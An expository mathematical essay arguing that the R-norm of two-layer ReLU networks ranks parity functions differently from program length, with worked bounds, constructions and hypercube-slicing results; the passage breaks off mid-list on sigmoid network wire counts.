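# The weight norm of parity and other functions with very short programs

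## Parity, program length and weight norm

The parity of a string of bits is even if the string contains an even number of ones, and odd otherwise. Computers use parity to catch errors. A memory that stores a parity bit with each byte can detect any single flipped bit, because the flip changes the parity. In most programming languages the function takes one line, such as `sum(bits) % 2`, and the same line works for strings of any length.

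A neural network with one hidden layer can compute parity too, but the total size of its weights, by a standard measure called the R-norm, has to grow in proportion to the number of bits. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2023) proved this in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*.

This mismatch bears on a common explanation of why neural networks do well on data they have not seen. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, and many researchers suspect that small weights produce simple functions. "Simple" could mean several things, the most ambitious being that the function has a short program. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that small weights correspond to short programs in networks that run the same weights in a loop at a fixed precision. Parity has a very short program,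 so it is a natural test case.

The mathematics is easier with +1 and −1 in place of bits. Let a 0 become +1 and a 1 become −1. The product of the inputs is then +1 when the number of ones is even and −1 when it is odd, since every one contributes a factor of −1. For two bits:

| Bits | Inputs x₁, x₂ | Number of ones | Parity x₁·x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | +1, +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 1 | +1, −1 | 1 | −1 |
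| 1 0 | −1, +1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 1 | −1, −1 | 2 | +1 |

*Full parity* is the product of all d inputs. *Sparse parity* is the product of k chosen inputs, and the other d − k are irrelevant. Flipping any relevant input flips the answer, so a rule that ignores even one relevant input gets half of all strings wrong.

### Program length

The program length of a function, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal machine, which is a machine that can run any suitably encoded program. The survey *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) uses the programming language LISP as an example and defines the measure first for strings, then for other objects, including functions.

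Program length depends on the machine. But a program written for one machine will run on another if an interpreter is put in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the program. So the program lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant, which depends on the machines and not on the function. *Algorithmic information theory* concludes that the choice of language hardly matters. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) is more cautious, because the constant can be arbitrarily large and can swamp the differences between short strings. That caution applies to parity, whose program is so short that the exact number of bits means little. Only statements about how the length grows with d hold on every machine.

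The program length of parity also depends on how the function is defined. Musat measures functions on strings of any length, so parity is a single function with a constant program length. But a network with one hidden layer has a fixed number of inputs, so it computes parity on exactly d bits. A program that specifies this function completely, for instance by printing its table of 2^d values, has to contain the number d. Writing d takes about log₂ d bits, or 10 bits for d = 1,000, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. The program length of full parity is therefore O(log d), meaning at most a constant multiple of log d once d is large. A string of n alternating pairs 01 can be shortened to "n repetitions of 01" in the same way. If the machine receives d as a side input, the program doesn't need to contain it, and the length falls to O(1), a constant that is the same for every d.

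Sparse parity costs more, because the program must also record which inputs count. There are C(d,k) ways to choose k inputs out of d. Number them in some standard order, and the program only has to store one index, which takes about log₂ C(d,k) bits on top of a constant when d and k come for free. For k = 10 and d = 1,000 there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets, so the index takes about 78 bits. (Ten separate positions at 10 bits each would take 100. The index saves the difference because the order of the ten does not matter.)

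Some subsets allow a shorter program because they have a very short description, such as "the first ten inputs". Most do not, by a counting argument that *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* sets out for strings. There are so few short programs that at least a fraction 1 − 1/2^c of all strings of a given length cannot be shortened by more than c bits. The same argument applies to subsets. Fewer than 2⁶⁷ programs are shorter than 67 bits, and each computes at most one function, so at d = 1,000 fewer than one in 1,700 of the ten-input parities has a program that short. This lower limit on program length involves no machine constant.

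Every parity has a very short program compared with most functions. A ±1-valued function on 20 bits has a table of 2²⁰ entries, a little over a million, and by the same counting argument most such tables have no description much shorter than the table itself.

### The squared weight norm of a two-layer network

A ReLU unit (short for rectified linear unit) takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, the bias, and returns the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With input weights w and bias b, its output is

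[w·x + b]₊ = max(0, w·x + b).

Along the direction of w the graph of this function is flat, bends once, and then rises with a slope equal to the length ‖w‖ of the weight vector. A two-layer network is a weighted sum of such units:

f(x) = a₁[w₁·x + b₁]₊ + … + a_m[w_m·x + b_m]₊ + c.

The network's squared weight norm is the sum of aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖² over all the units, excluding biases. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and the *representation cost* of a function is the smallest norm of any setting that computes it.

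*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) suggests measuring a network's complexity by the size of its weights rather than their number. It reports experiments with two-layer networks of increasing width, trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. A network with 32 hidden units already fitted every training example. By the textbook account, wider networks should then have started to overfit, but the error on new images kept falling as the width increased, even after the network had more weights than there were training examples. There was still no significant overfitting with five per cent random noise in the labels. Something other than the number of units was therefore limiting overfitting, possibly a norm of the weights. The experiments do not establish this, and Neyshabur and his colleagues say they do not know what the hidden measure of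 complexity is, but their suggestion led to an exact theory of what the norm measures.

The theory starts from a piece of algebra in the same paper. Take one hidden unit and multiply its input weights and its bias by some positive number s, while dividing its output weight by s. The ReLU lets positive factors pass straight through, so the function does not change:

(a/s)·[s·w·x + s·b]₊ = a·[w·x + b]₊.

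This rescaling changes the unit's contribution to the squared norm from a² + ‖w‖² to a²/s² + s²‖w‖². The product of the two new terms is a²‖w‖² for every s, so by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means their sum is at least 2|a|·‖w‖. The sum reaches this minimum when the terms are equal, at s² = |a|/‖w‖. For example, if a unit has an input weight vector of length 4 and an output weight of 1, its squares add up to 17. Halving the input weights and the bias and doubling the output weight leaves the unit's function unchanged but reduces the sum to 8, which is the minimum, 2 × 1 × 4.

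Every unit admits its own rescaling, so for the whole network

least sum of squares = 2 × (|a₁|·‖w₁‖ + … + |a_m|·‖w_m‖).

The product |a|·‖w‖ on the right-hand side is the amount by which the slope of a·[w·x + b]₊ changes at its bend, so penalising squared weights in effect penalises bending. Widening the network by replacing one unit with two copies, each with half the output weight, leaves the sum on the right unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that once a network has more hidden units than training examples, minimising the loss plus weight decay gives the same result as it would with infinitely many units.

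### The R-norm

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, study how small the weight norm of an infinite-width network can be when it represents a given function. They use half the sum of squared weights, which removes the factor of 2, and do not penalize the biases. The rescaling above also multiplies the bias, and they point out that penalizing biases would substantially change the definitions and results.

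For functions of a single input, they found that the cost is exactly the larger of two quantities: the total change of slope, ∫|f″(x)| dx, and the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the far left and the far right. The second quantity is needed because straight lines can have a nonzero cost in this set-up. The function f(x) = x has a constant slope, but a network of ReLU units has to build it as [x]₊ − [−x]₊, at a cost of 2.

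Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the theory to any number of inputs and got rid of this correction by adding one linear unit whose weights escape the penalty. The resulting cost is the R-norm. Scale every input weight vector to length 1. The R-norm of f is then the smallest possible value of |a₁| + |a₂| + … over all ways of writing

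f(x) = a₁[w₁·x + b₁]₊ + a₂[w₂·x + b₂]₊ + … + v·x + c,

where the affine part v·x + c costs nothing and the sum may run over infinitely many units or become an integral. In weight-decay terms, the least sum of squares over the ReLU units is twice the R-norm. Every affine function has R-norm zero. That includes the parity of a single input, which is just the input itself.

Parity is defined only on the 2^d strings of +1s and −1s, while a network also returns a value at every point between them. Ardeshir and colleagues therefore measure the R-norm over the ball of radius √d, the smallest ball around the origin that contains all the strings. They define the R-norm needed to fit parity as the smallest R-norm of any function on the ball that equals parity at every string, whatever its values elsewhere.

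With many inputs, the R-norm in general has no formula as short as the one for a single input. Ongie and colleagues express it through the Radon transform, which records the integral of a function over every hyperplane. A short formula does exist for *ridge functions*, which depend on the input only through one weighted sum. Such a function can be written as f(x) = φ(u), where u = w·x and ‖w‖ = 1. Its R-norm is the total change in the slope of φ between −√d and √d, with increases and decreases both counted as positive. If the slope rises steadily from 0 to 1, the R-norm is the same as for a single sharp corner between those slopes. If the slope rises to 1 and then returns to 0, the R-norm is twice as large.

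Two-bit parity makes a small worked example. The function |x₁ + x₂| − 1 equals +1 when the inputs agree, where the sum is 2 or −2, and −1 when they differ, where the sum is 0. It therefore matches all four rows of the table. It is a ridge function along the diagonal: with u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 it becomes φ(u) = √2·|u| − 1. The slope of φ is −√2 to the left of zero and +√2 to the right, so it changes once, by 2√2, and the R-norm is about 2.83. The weights give the same answer. As a network the function is

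[x₁ + x₂]₊ + [−x₁ − x₂]₊ − 1,

with two units, each with output weight 1 and an input weight vector of length √2, and 1·√2 + 1·√2 = 2√2. The squares of these weights add up to 6, and the best rescaling brings them down to 4√2, or about 5.66.

### Two orderings of functions

A penalty on weights ranks functions that fit the training data equally well by their representation cost. Of two such functions, training selects the one with the lower cost, provided that it finds the minimum. In *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021) treat two costs as the same measure of complexity if one is a strictly increasing function of the other, since both then give the same ranking. By this definition, the norm, its square and half its square are the same measure.

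The order in which weight norm ranks functions depends on the architecture, even among networks that compute exactly the same set of functions. Dai and colleagues show this for networks without ReLUs, which compute only linear functions. In a fully connected network with one output, the weight norm ranks linear functions by the Euclidean length of their coefficient vector. In a two-layer "diagonal" network, where each input passes through its own weight before the final sum, it ranks them by the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The fully connected network therefore ranks the coefficients (0.7, 0.7) slightly lower than (1, 0), at 0.99 against 1, while the diagonal network ranks them much higher, at 1.4 against 1. A function's weight norm is thus defined only for a given architecture.

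Stated exactly, the question about parity is whether, for a fixed kind of network, ordering functions by representation cost gives the same order as program length, allowing for the machine-dependent constant in program length. The comparison has to hold the scale of the outputs fixed, because doubling a function doubles its R-norm but adds only a few bits to its program. Parities satisfy this condition, since their values are always ±1. Given d, full parity has a program of constant length, while the parity of ten randomly chosen inputs needs about log₂ C(d,10) bits, which grows without limit as d increases. On any machine, then, full parity has the shorter program once d is large enough, although it depends on every input and the other parity depends on only ten. A norm that ordered functions as program length does would have to rank full parity as the simpler of the two.

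## The case that norm and program length differ: parity in a two-layer network

In a two-layer network, the R-norm puts these two parities in the opposite order from program length. With 1,000 bits, any function that fits full parity has an R-norm of at least 125. The parity of ten inputs needs an R-norm of at most about 51, whichever ten they are, even though its program is longer than full parity's for most choices of the ten.

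The numbers come from three theorems that Ardeshir and colleagues proved about full parity:

- A ridge function that fits it costs order d^(3/2).
- An average of many ridge functions fits it at order d.
- Nothing that fits it costs less than order d.

"Order d" here means between two fixed multiples of d. They ask whether small weights favour functions that vary in only a few directions. They do not discuss Kolmogorov complexity, so the comparison with program length is an inference from their results. The theorems allow any number of hidden units and real-valued weights of unlimited precision.

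### The cost along a single direction

Parity depends only on the sum of the inputs. A string with m ones has m entries equal to −1, so its entries add up to d − 2m and its parity is (−1)^m. As a consequence, one hidden layer of ReLU units with modest weights can compute any parity exactly, which *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) describes as a folklore result. The sum takes the d + 1 values −d, −d + 2, …, d, and the parity flips at each step. Plotting parity against the sum and joining the points with straight lines gives a zigzag with d pieces and d − 1 corners.

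To price the zigzag, measure position along the diagonal by u = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d, so that the direction has length 1. Neighbouring values of u are 2/√d apart, and the zigzag rises or falls by 2 between them. Its slope is therefore √d or −√d, each corner changes the slope by 2√d, and

R-norm of the zigzag = 2(d − 1)√d.

For d = 2 this is 2√2, the weight norm of |x₁ + x₂| − 1. For d = 100 it is 99 × 20 = 1,980.

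Changing the direction or smoothing the curve cannot lower the R-norm by much. Ardeshir and colleagues show that every ridge function within 1/2 of full parity at every string has an R-norm of at least d^(3/2)/(2√2), which is about 354 at d = 100. The argument is easiest to follow for an exact fit, where it also gives a better constant.

Suppose f(x) = φ(w·x) fits full parity, with ‖w‖ = 1. No entry of w can be zero, because flipping that input would reverse the parity without changing w·x. The value of w·x is smallest when every input has the opposite sign to its weight. If we start there and flip the inputs one at a time until every sign agrees, flipping input i raises w·x by 2|wᵢ| and reverses the parity. So φ must change by 2 at each of the d flips, alternately rising and falling. Its average slope over the interval that w·x crosses when input i flips is therefore 1/|wᵢ| in size, and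 the sign of the slope alternates from one flip to the next.

Somewhere on each stretch the slope is at least as steep as its average. Between two neighbouring stretches i and j, then, the slope changes by at least 1/|wᵢ| + 1/|wⱼ|. Adding these changes up counts every stretch twice, apart from the first and the last, which count once. The total is at least

1/|w₁| + 1/|w₂| + … + 1/|w_d|.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least d²/(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The denominator is at most √d for a vector of length 1, so the R-norm is at least d²/√d = d^(3/2), or 1,000 at d = 100.

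We can flip the inputs in any order, so we flip the two with the largest weights first and last. The two terms that count only once are then the smallest of the d terms, so together they make up at most a fraction 2/d of the sum. This raises the bound to 2(1 − 1/d)·d^(3/2) = 2(d − 1)√d, which closes the remaining gap. The plain zigzag along the diagonal therefore has the smallest weight norm of any ridge function that fits full parity.

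### Averaging over many directions

Most of the zigzag's weight norm comes from fitting a small fraction of strings. At d = 100, about 96 per cent of all strings have a sum between −20 and 20, but 80 of the zigzag's 101 points lie outside that range. Ardeshir and colleagues avoid this extra norm by using only the middle of the zigzag, in a great many directions at once.

Let d be even, and let w be a direction whose entries are all +1 or −1. For any string x, w·x is the number of places where x agrees with w minus the number where it disagrees, which is always even because d is even. Let the bump be a ridge function that is zero until w·x reaches −1, rises to 1 at w·x = 0, falls back to zero at w·x = 1 and stays there. The bump equals 1 on strings that agree with w in exactly half their places and 0 on all other strings.

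These strings all differ from w in d/2 places, so they have the same parity. If its sign matches that parity, the bump returns the correct answer on these strings and 0 on all others.

We next add up the bumps for all 2^d directions. When d = 4, there are sixteen directions. Each bump equals the parity on six strings and is zero on the other ten, so by symmetry, six bumps equal the parity on each string and the rest are zero. The sum is therefore 6 times the parity, and dividing by 6 gives an exact fit. In general, the divisor is C(d,d/2), the number of ways to choose half of the d places.

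The slope of a bump runs through 0, √d, −√d and 0, so the changes add up to 4√d. The R-norm of a sum is at most the sum of the R-norms, which gives

R-norm of the average ≤ 4√d × 2^d / C(d,d/2) ≈ 5.01d.

The approximation uses C(d,d/2)/2^d ≈ √(2/(πd)). At d = 100, each bump has a weight norm of 40 and is correct on 7.96 per cent of the strings. At that rate, covering all of them takes a norm of 40/0.0796, or about 503, roughly a quarter of the zigzag's norm.

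The constant 5.01 can be lowered. Since w·x takes only even values, each bump can widen to reach zero at −2 and 2 without covering any more strings. This halves its slopes and reduces the total to about 251. The construction needs an enormous number of hidden units, but Ardeshir and colleagues show that a close approximation needs far fewer.

The result is a surprising answer to the researchers' own question. A function of a single direction fits full parity perfectly, but once d is large, a network that fits parity with the smallest possible weights computes a function that varies in many directions.

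Averaging also reduces the norm for functions other than parity. Ardeshir and colleagues study cosine waves along the diagonal, cos(2πu/ρ), where ρ is the period. Over a range of periods, a ridge function that stays within a fixed small error of the wave on all strings needs a norm of order √d/ρ², while averaging reduces this to √d/ρ, up to logarithmic factors. For even d, full parity is the case ρ = 4/√d, up to sign. Substituting this period gives the powers d^(3/2) and d again.

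### Why no fit costs less than order d

Averaging reduced the weight norm needed for parity by a factor of about √d. The third theorem shows that no two-layer network can reduce it by another such factor. The theorem uses the correlation of a function g with parity, which is the average of g(x) times the parity of x over all 2^d strings.

If g fits parity exactly, every one of these products is 1, so the correlation is 1. The free affine part v·x + c contributes nothing to it. A constant has zero correlation because half of the strings are even and half are odd. A single input times full parity is the parity of the remaining inputs, which also averages to zero. All of the correlation must therefore come from the ReLU units. Write cⱼ for the correlation of unit j, with its input weights scaled to length 1, and aⱼ for its output weight. Then

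a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … = 1.

Ardeshir and colleagues prove that for d ≥ 8 no unit has a correlation with parity larger than 8/d in absolute value, whatever its weights and bias. The absolute values of the output weights must therefore sum to at least d/8, which is 12.5 at d = 100.

The bound of 8/d carries the whole theorem, and its proof is a piece of geometry. Think of the strings as the corners of a d-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one input. Choose two inputs i and j, and group the corners into squares: a string x, the string xⁱ with input i flipped, the string xʲ with input j flipped, and the string xⁱʲ with both flipped. The first and last have the same parity, and the middle two have the opposite one. So if r is the output of the unit, the square contributes to the correlation, up to sign, the quantity

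r(x) − r(xⁱ) − r(xʲ) + r(xⁱʲ).

A ReLU unit is affine on each side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. When all four corners of a square lie on the same side, flipping input i changes r by the same amount whether or not input j has been flipped, so the four terms cancel.

For example, suppose d = 4 and the four weights and the bias are all 1/2. With the last two inputs fixed at +1, the four sign combinations of the first two give outputs of 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and 2.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. With the last two inputs fixed at +1 and −1, the weighted sums plus bias are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, so the corresponding sum is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.

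Only the squares that the hyperplane slices can contribute, and they can't contribute much. Flipping input i changes r by at most 2|wᵢ|, and this happens twice in the expression, so the four terms come to at most 4|wᵢ|, or |wᵢ| per corner. Hence

size of the correlation ≤ |wᵢ| × (fraction of squares sliced).

We still need to find two inputs for which both factors are small. The squared weights sum to 1, so at most a quarter of the inputs have a weight of 2/√d or more.

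The other factor depends on how many edges of the cube a single hyperplane can slice. In *Improved lower bound for hypercube edge slicing*, Sauermann and Xu (2025) define a hyperplane as slicing an edge if the edge's two ends lie strictly on opposite sides of it. (If a unit's hyperplane passes through a string, a tiny change to the bias moves it off the string and barely alters the correlation.) O'Neil showed in 1971 that one hyperplane slices at most a fraction of order 1/√d of the edges, and *Slicing the hypercube is not easy* (2021) notes that this bound is sharp. At d = 100 the maximum is 7.96 per cent, attained by a hyperplane that separates the strings with at most 50 ones from the rest.

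For d ≥ 8 this maximum is below 1/√d. Each of the d inputs has the same number of edges, so at most half of the inputs can have a fraction 2/√d or more of their edges sliced. Excluding these inputs and the quarter with large weights leaves at least a quarter of the inputs, which is at least two when d ≥ 8. Let i and j be two of the remaining inputs.

A path once around a square crosses the hyperplane an even number of times, so a sliced square has at least two sliced edges. Each square has only two edges in each of its two directions. If the fraction of sliced edges in each direction is less than 2/√d, the fraction of sliced squares is less than 4/√d. The correlation is then at most (2/√d) × (4/√d) = 8/d, which completes the proof.

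| | R-norm | At d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest ridge function that fits full parity | 2(d − 1)√d | 1,980 |
| Average of bumps in all directions | about 5.01d | 503 |
| Floor for every function that fits | d/8 | 12.5 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 40, so the theorems establish how the norm grows but bound the constant only loosely. The 1/d rate for a single unit is correct, however. At d = 100, one bump has a correlation of 0.0796 with parity. The output weights of its three units total 40, so at least one unit has a correlation with parity of about 0.002 or more, which is 0.2/d.

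The R-norm still grows at least linearly with d when the fit is only approximate. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that a function whose root-mean-square error over all strings is at most 1 − α has an R-norm of at least αd/8. The function that returns 0 everywhere has an error of 1 and an R-norm of 0, but reducing the error to 0.9 already requires an R-norm of at least d/80. Leaving the affine part out of the norm also makes little difference. Ardeshir and colleagues show that the results hold, with different constants, when the network has to build that part from ReLU units whose weights count toward the norm.

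The R-norm of parity grows linearly in d, so it is large only in comparison with parity's program. Doubling the number of bits from 100 to 200 raises the lower bound on the norm from 12.5 to 25, and the norm of the averaged bumps from about 503 to about 1,004. A norm of a few hundred is no obstacle to a network. But the program hardly grows at all, which is a problem for equating norm with program length.

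### Parities on some of the inputs

The parity of k chosen inputs needs a weight norm of order k, however many irrelevant inputs there are. The upper bound comes from a network that builds the bumps from the k relevant inputs and gives every other input a weight of zero. Its norm is about 5.01k for even k, which does not depend on d. Ardeshir and colleagues cite a more general result from Francis Bach, that a function depending on only k directions of its input needs no larger a norm than its k-dimensional version.

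The lower bound follows from fixing all the irrelevant inputs at +1 in any network that fits the parity of k inputs. Their weighted contribution to each unit is then a constant, which becomes part of the bias, and the R-norm does not count biases. Removing these inputs' weights cannot make any unit's input weight vector longer. The resulting network computes the full parity of the remaining k inputs, and its R-norm is no larger than the original's. For k ≥ 8 its R-norm is at least k/8, so the original's is too.

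The same step works on a network that fits full parity. Fixing some inputs at +1 leaves a network that computes the parity of the others, without increasing the norm. The minimum norm for full parity is therefore at least the minimum norm for the parity of any subset of its inputs. This also covers odd numbers of inputs, which the bump construction left out, because the minimum norm for the parity of nine inputs is no more than that for ten.

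### The comparison with program length

The following compares the bounds on the R-norm with the program lengths for d = 1,000. The program lengths count only the bits needed to specify which inputs are relevant, given d and the number of relevant inputs.

| Function of 1,000 bits | Bits to specify the inputs | R-norm at least | R-norm at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten random inputs | 78 | 1.25 | 51 |
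| Parity of 500 random inputs | 995 | 62.5 | 2,508 |
| Full parity | 0 | 125 | 5,015 |

The last two rows compare full parity with the parity of a random half of the inputs. Full parity has a program of about log₂ d bits, while the parity of a random half usually needs about d bits, because there are nearly 2^d halves to choose from. With a million inputs, that is about 20 bits against about a million. Yet both functions have an R-norm of order d, and for every even d from 16 up, the bounds put the ratio of full parity's R-norm to the other's between 1 and about 80. Full parity therefore never has the smaller R-norm, so any difference in R-norm is in the opposite direction to the difference in program length.

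The R-norm and program length can put the same two functions in opposite orders, so the norm is not just a coarse version of program length that misses some differences. As the first row of the table shows, the R-norm is at most about 51 for the parity of ten inputs and at least d/8 for full parity, so from d = 412 onwards every ten-input parity has a strictly smaller R-norm than full parity. But for most choices of the ten inputs, the ten-input parity has the greater program length once d is large enough. Applying an increasing function to the norm would not change its order, so it could not remove this disagreement.

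The reversal comes from a symmetry. Reordering the inputs only rearranges the entries of each unit's weight vector, which doesn't change the vector's length. A parity's R-norm therefore depends on how many inputs count but not on which ones, so all parities of ten inputs have exactly the same R-norm, whether the ten are the first ten or are scattered at random. Program length depends mostly on which inputs count, since their number takes only a few bits to specify. The 78 bits in the table all identify which ten inputs count.

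A function can depend on many inputs without having a large R-norm. The majority function on an odd number of bits returns +1 if most of the inputs are +1, and −1 otherwise. It depends on all d inputs, and its program is about as short as that of full parity. Because the sum of the inputs is always odd, a two-layer network can compute majority by clipping the sum to the range from −1 to 1. The clipped function has two corners, each changing the slope by √d, so majority has an R-norm of at most 2√d. At d = 1,001, this is about 63, while the R-norm of full parity is at least 125. As the sum rises from −d to d, the answer changes once for majority and d times for parity. These changes add to the R-norm even when one short line of code produces all of them.

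## How many hidden units parity needs

The R-norm does not count hidden units, so a very wide network can still have a small norm. For full parity, there is a tradeoff between width and norm. The network that computes parity with about d units has a norm of order d^(3/2), while the networks known to reach a norm of order d are much wider.

### About d units that read one sum

The narrow network computes the zigzag. Every unit reads the plain sum of the inputs, s = x₁ + … + x_d, and the units differ only in their biases and output weights. For d = 4 the sum takes five values, and parity alternates between them:

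```
+1   *       *       *
      \     / \     /
       \   /   \   /
        \ /     \ /
-1       *       *
    -4  -2   0   2   4
```

Four units and an output constant produce this curve:

f = 1 − [s + 4]₊ + 2[s + 2]₊ − 2[s]₊ + 2[s − 2]₊.

The first unit starts the descent at s = −4. Each of the others switches on at a corner and reverses the slope.

| Sum s | Constant | −[s + 4]₊ | 2[s + 2]₊ | −2[s]₊ | 2[s − 2]₊ | Output |
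|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −6 | 8 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −8 | 12 | −8 | 4 | 1 |

The same pattern works for any d. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that d units reading the same sum are enough, and treats the result as already known. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* gives a count of k + 1 units for the parity of k chosen inputs. With a free affine part, d − 1 units are enough, because the first unit is linear between −d and d and the affine part can replace it.

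A network whose units all receive the same weighted sum needs at least d − 1 hidden units to compute parity. The flipping argument for ridge functions shows that the output must alternately rise and fall, d times in total. That takes d − 1 changes of slope, and each unit supplies one. The argument holds even if the network only has to get the sign right.

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) first builds the parity of k inputs from 2^k units, one for each setting of the inputs. It then finds networks for three inputs with six units and with four, whose outputs have the correct sign. The zigzag computes the exact values for three inputs with only three units and an output constant.

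### More units for a smaller norm

Averaging over many directions lowers the norm to order d, but the exact version uses a bump in every direction. Opposite directions share a bump, so there are 2^(d−1) bumps, each made of three hidden units. At d = 100 that is about 1.9 × 10³⁰ units.

Ardeshir and colleagues show that most of these units are unnecessary if the network only has to come within a fixed error of parity at every string. Their network averages sawtooths, which are ridge functions that equal parity on every string with |w·x| ≤ t and 0 on all other strings, where t is the reach of the sawtooth. A bump has reach 0 and the full zigzag has reach d. A sawtooth needs t + 1 units, up to a constant factor. The sawtooths in the average all have the same reach, and their directions are chosen at random.

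The network needs enough directions for their sawtooths to cover the strings evenly. Nearly the same number of sawtooths must cover each string, or the average will be too large on some strings and too small on others. The chance that a given string's coverage is far from the average falls exponentially with the number of sawtooths that cover it. Since there are 2^d strings, order d sawtooths must cover each one. Each sawtooth covers only about a 1/√d fraction of the strings, so the network needs order d^(3/2) sawtooths.

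Once the reach t exceeds about √d, each sawtooth covers most strings, so fewer directions are enough. Up to constants, the bound on the number of units is then d²/t and the bound on the norm is t√d, so their product stays at d^(5/2) from the averaged network to the zigzag.

| Network for full parity | Hidden units | R-norm | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | d | 2(d − 1)√d | exact |
| Average over random directions | order d^(3/2) | order d | within a fixed error |
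| Bumps in all directions | 3 × 2^(d−1) | about 5.01d | exact |

The exponential width in the last row comes from the construction, and these theorems do not show that an exact fit with a norm of order d must be that wide. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that, with a free affine part, some least-norm fit to n training examples has at most n − (d + 1) units. For two-bit parity the bound is 4 − 3 = 1 unit, which is enough because the parity equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1 = 2[x₁ + x₂]₊ − (x₁ + x₂) − 1. For all 2^d strings the bound is 2^d − (d + 1), which is still exponential in d. The theorems also leave open whether one network could have both order d units and a norm of order d.

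### Every square needs a unit

The squares of the cube, which gave the lower bound on the norm, also give a lower bound on the number of units. For a network that computes g, the alternating sum over the corners of a square

g(x) − g(xⁱ) − g(xʲ) + g(xⁱʲ)

is 4 or −4 if g is parity. It cannot be zero even if g only has the right sign everywhere, because the four terms then all have the same sign. Since only units whose hyperplanes slice the square contribute to this sum, every square needs at least one such unit.

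O'Neil's limit on edges now limits how many squares one unit can deal with. Klein (2022), in *Slicing all Edges of an n-cube Requires n^(2/3) Hyperplanes*, gives its exact form: one hyperplane slices at most ⌈d/2⌉·C(d,⌈d/2⌉) of the d·2^(d−1) edges. Let p be this maximum as a fraction of all edges, which is about √(2/(πd)). A sliced square has at least two sliced edges among its four, so the fraction of squares that one hyperplane slices is at most 2p. A two-layer network for parity therefore needs at least

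1/(2p) ≈ 0.63√d

hidden units. (As before, a tiny shift of the bias moves a hyperplane off any string that it passes through.) At d = 100 the bound is 7 units, and at d = 10,000 it is 63. The zigzag uses 100 and 10,000.

Like the norm, then, the number of units must grow as a power of d, while parity's program grows at most logarithmically.

### Threshold units and the edges of the cube

For more than fifty years, mathematicians have studied the closely related problem of how many hyperplanes it takes to slice every edge of the cube. They study it because of its link to *threshold units*, which output 1 if their weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Parity changes along every edge. If no first-layer unit changes along some edge, the later layers receive the same input at both ends, so the network gives the same output at both. The first-layer hyperplanes of a network that computes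 parity must therefore slice every edge, however deep the network is.

O'Neil's limit shows that this problem needs at least order √d hyperplanes. *Slicing the hypercube is not easy* raised the exponent from 1/2 to 0.51. Up to logarithmic factors, Klein then raised it to 2/3, and Sauermann and Xu to 13/19, or about 0.68.

ReLU units do not have to slice every edge, because a unit's output can change along an edge that does not cross its bend. The method of Sauermann and Xu still works for squares. They find a string that is too far from most of the hyperplanes for those to slice any edge next to it, then show that the remaining hyperplanes are few enough that a random edge at the string can miss them all. A random square at the string can miss them in the same way, because its corners are at most two flips away and it has only four edges. The exponent 13/19 therefore holds for two-layer ReLU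 networks too. This improves nothing in practice, because their theorem divides by 10¹¹ and a power of log d, so the bound is below one until d reaches about 10²⁰.

Fewer than d hyperplanes can slice every edge of the d-dimensional cube. Paterson found five that slice every edge of the six-dimensional cube, which led to an upper bound of about 5d/6 in 1971. *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube* (Soiffer, Itty and colleagues, 2026) lowered this to about 4d/5 by finding eight hyperplanes that slice all 5,120 edges of the ten-dimensional cube. Two of the ideas came from search programs written by a language model, and the researchers combined them by hand.

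Hyperplanes that slice every edge also slice every square, so this upper bound means that no argument based only on sliced squares can show that ReLU networks need more than about 4d/5 units. The bound does not give a parity network with 4d/5 units of either kind. Slicing every edge separates neighbouring strings, but two strings that differ in three places also have opposite parity, and they can still lie on the same side of every hyperplane.

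The usual conjecture is that slicing all edges of the d-dimensional hypercube takes order d hyperplanes. *Nondegenerate hyperplane covers of the hypercube* (2025) proves this when the weights are integers between −C and C for a fixed C, and Soiffer and colleagues give the bound as d/(4C). So threshold networks of any depth, with weights of limited size and precision, need order d units in their first layer to compute parity.

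### Sigmoid networks and the number of wires

Limiting the size of the weights also gives a much stronger bound for two-layer networks with smooth units. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) studies units that output 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for a weighted sum z. In its main setting, weights and biases are at most some power of d, and the outputs for even and odd strings differ by at least one over a power of d. It counts both units and *wires*, which are connections with a nonzero weight.

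With one hidden layer, order d² wires are enough for parity, and at least order d²/log² d are necessary. The lower bound adapts a method that Paturi and Saks developed for threshold units in the 1990s, and replaces the network by a ratio of two polynomials:

1. Choose a cutoff D. On strings of bits, a polynomial of degree at most D reproduces any unit that reads at most D inputs.
2. If the network has E wires, at most E/D units read more inputs than that. A ratio of polynomials of degree about log² d approximates each of them very closely.
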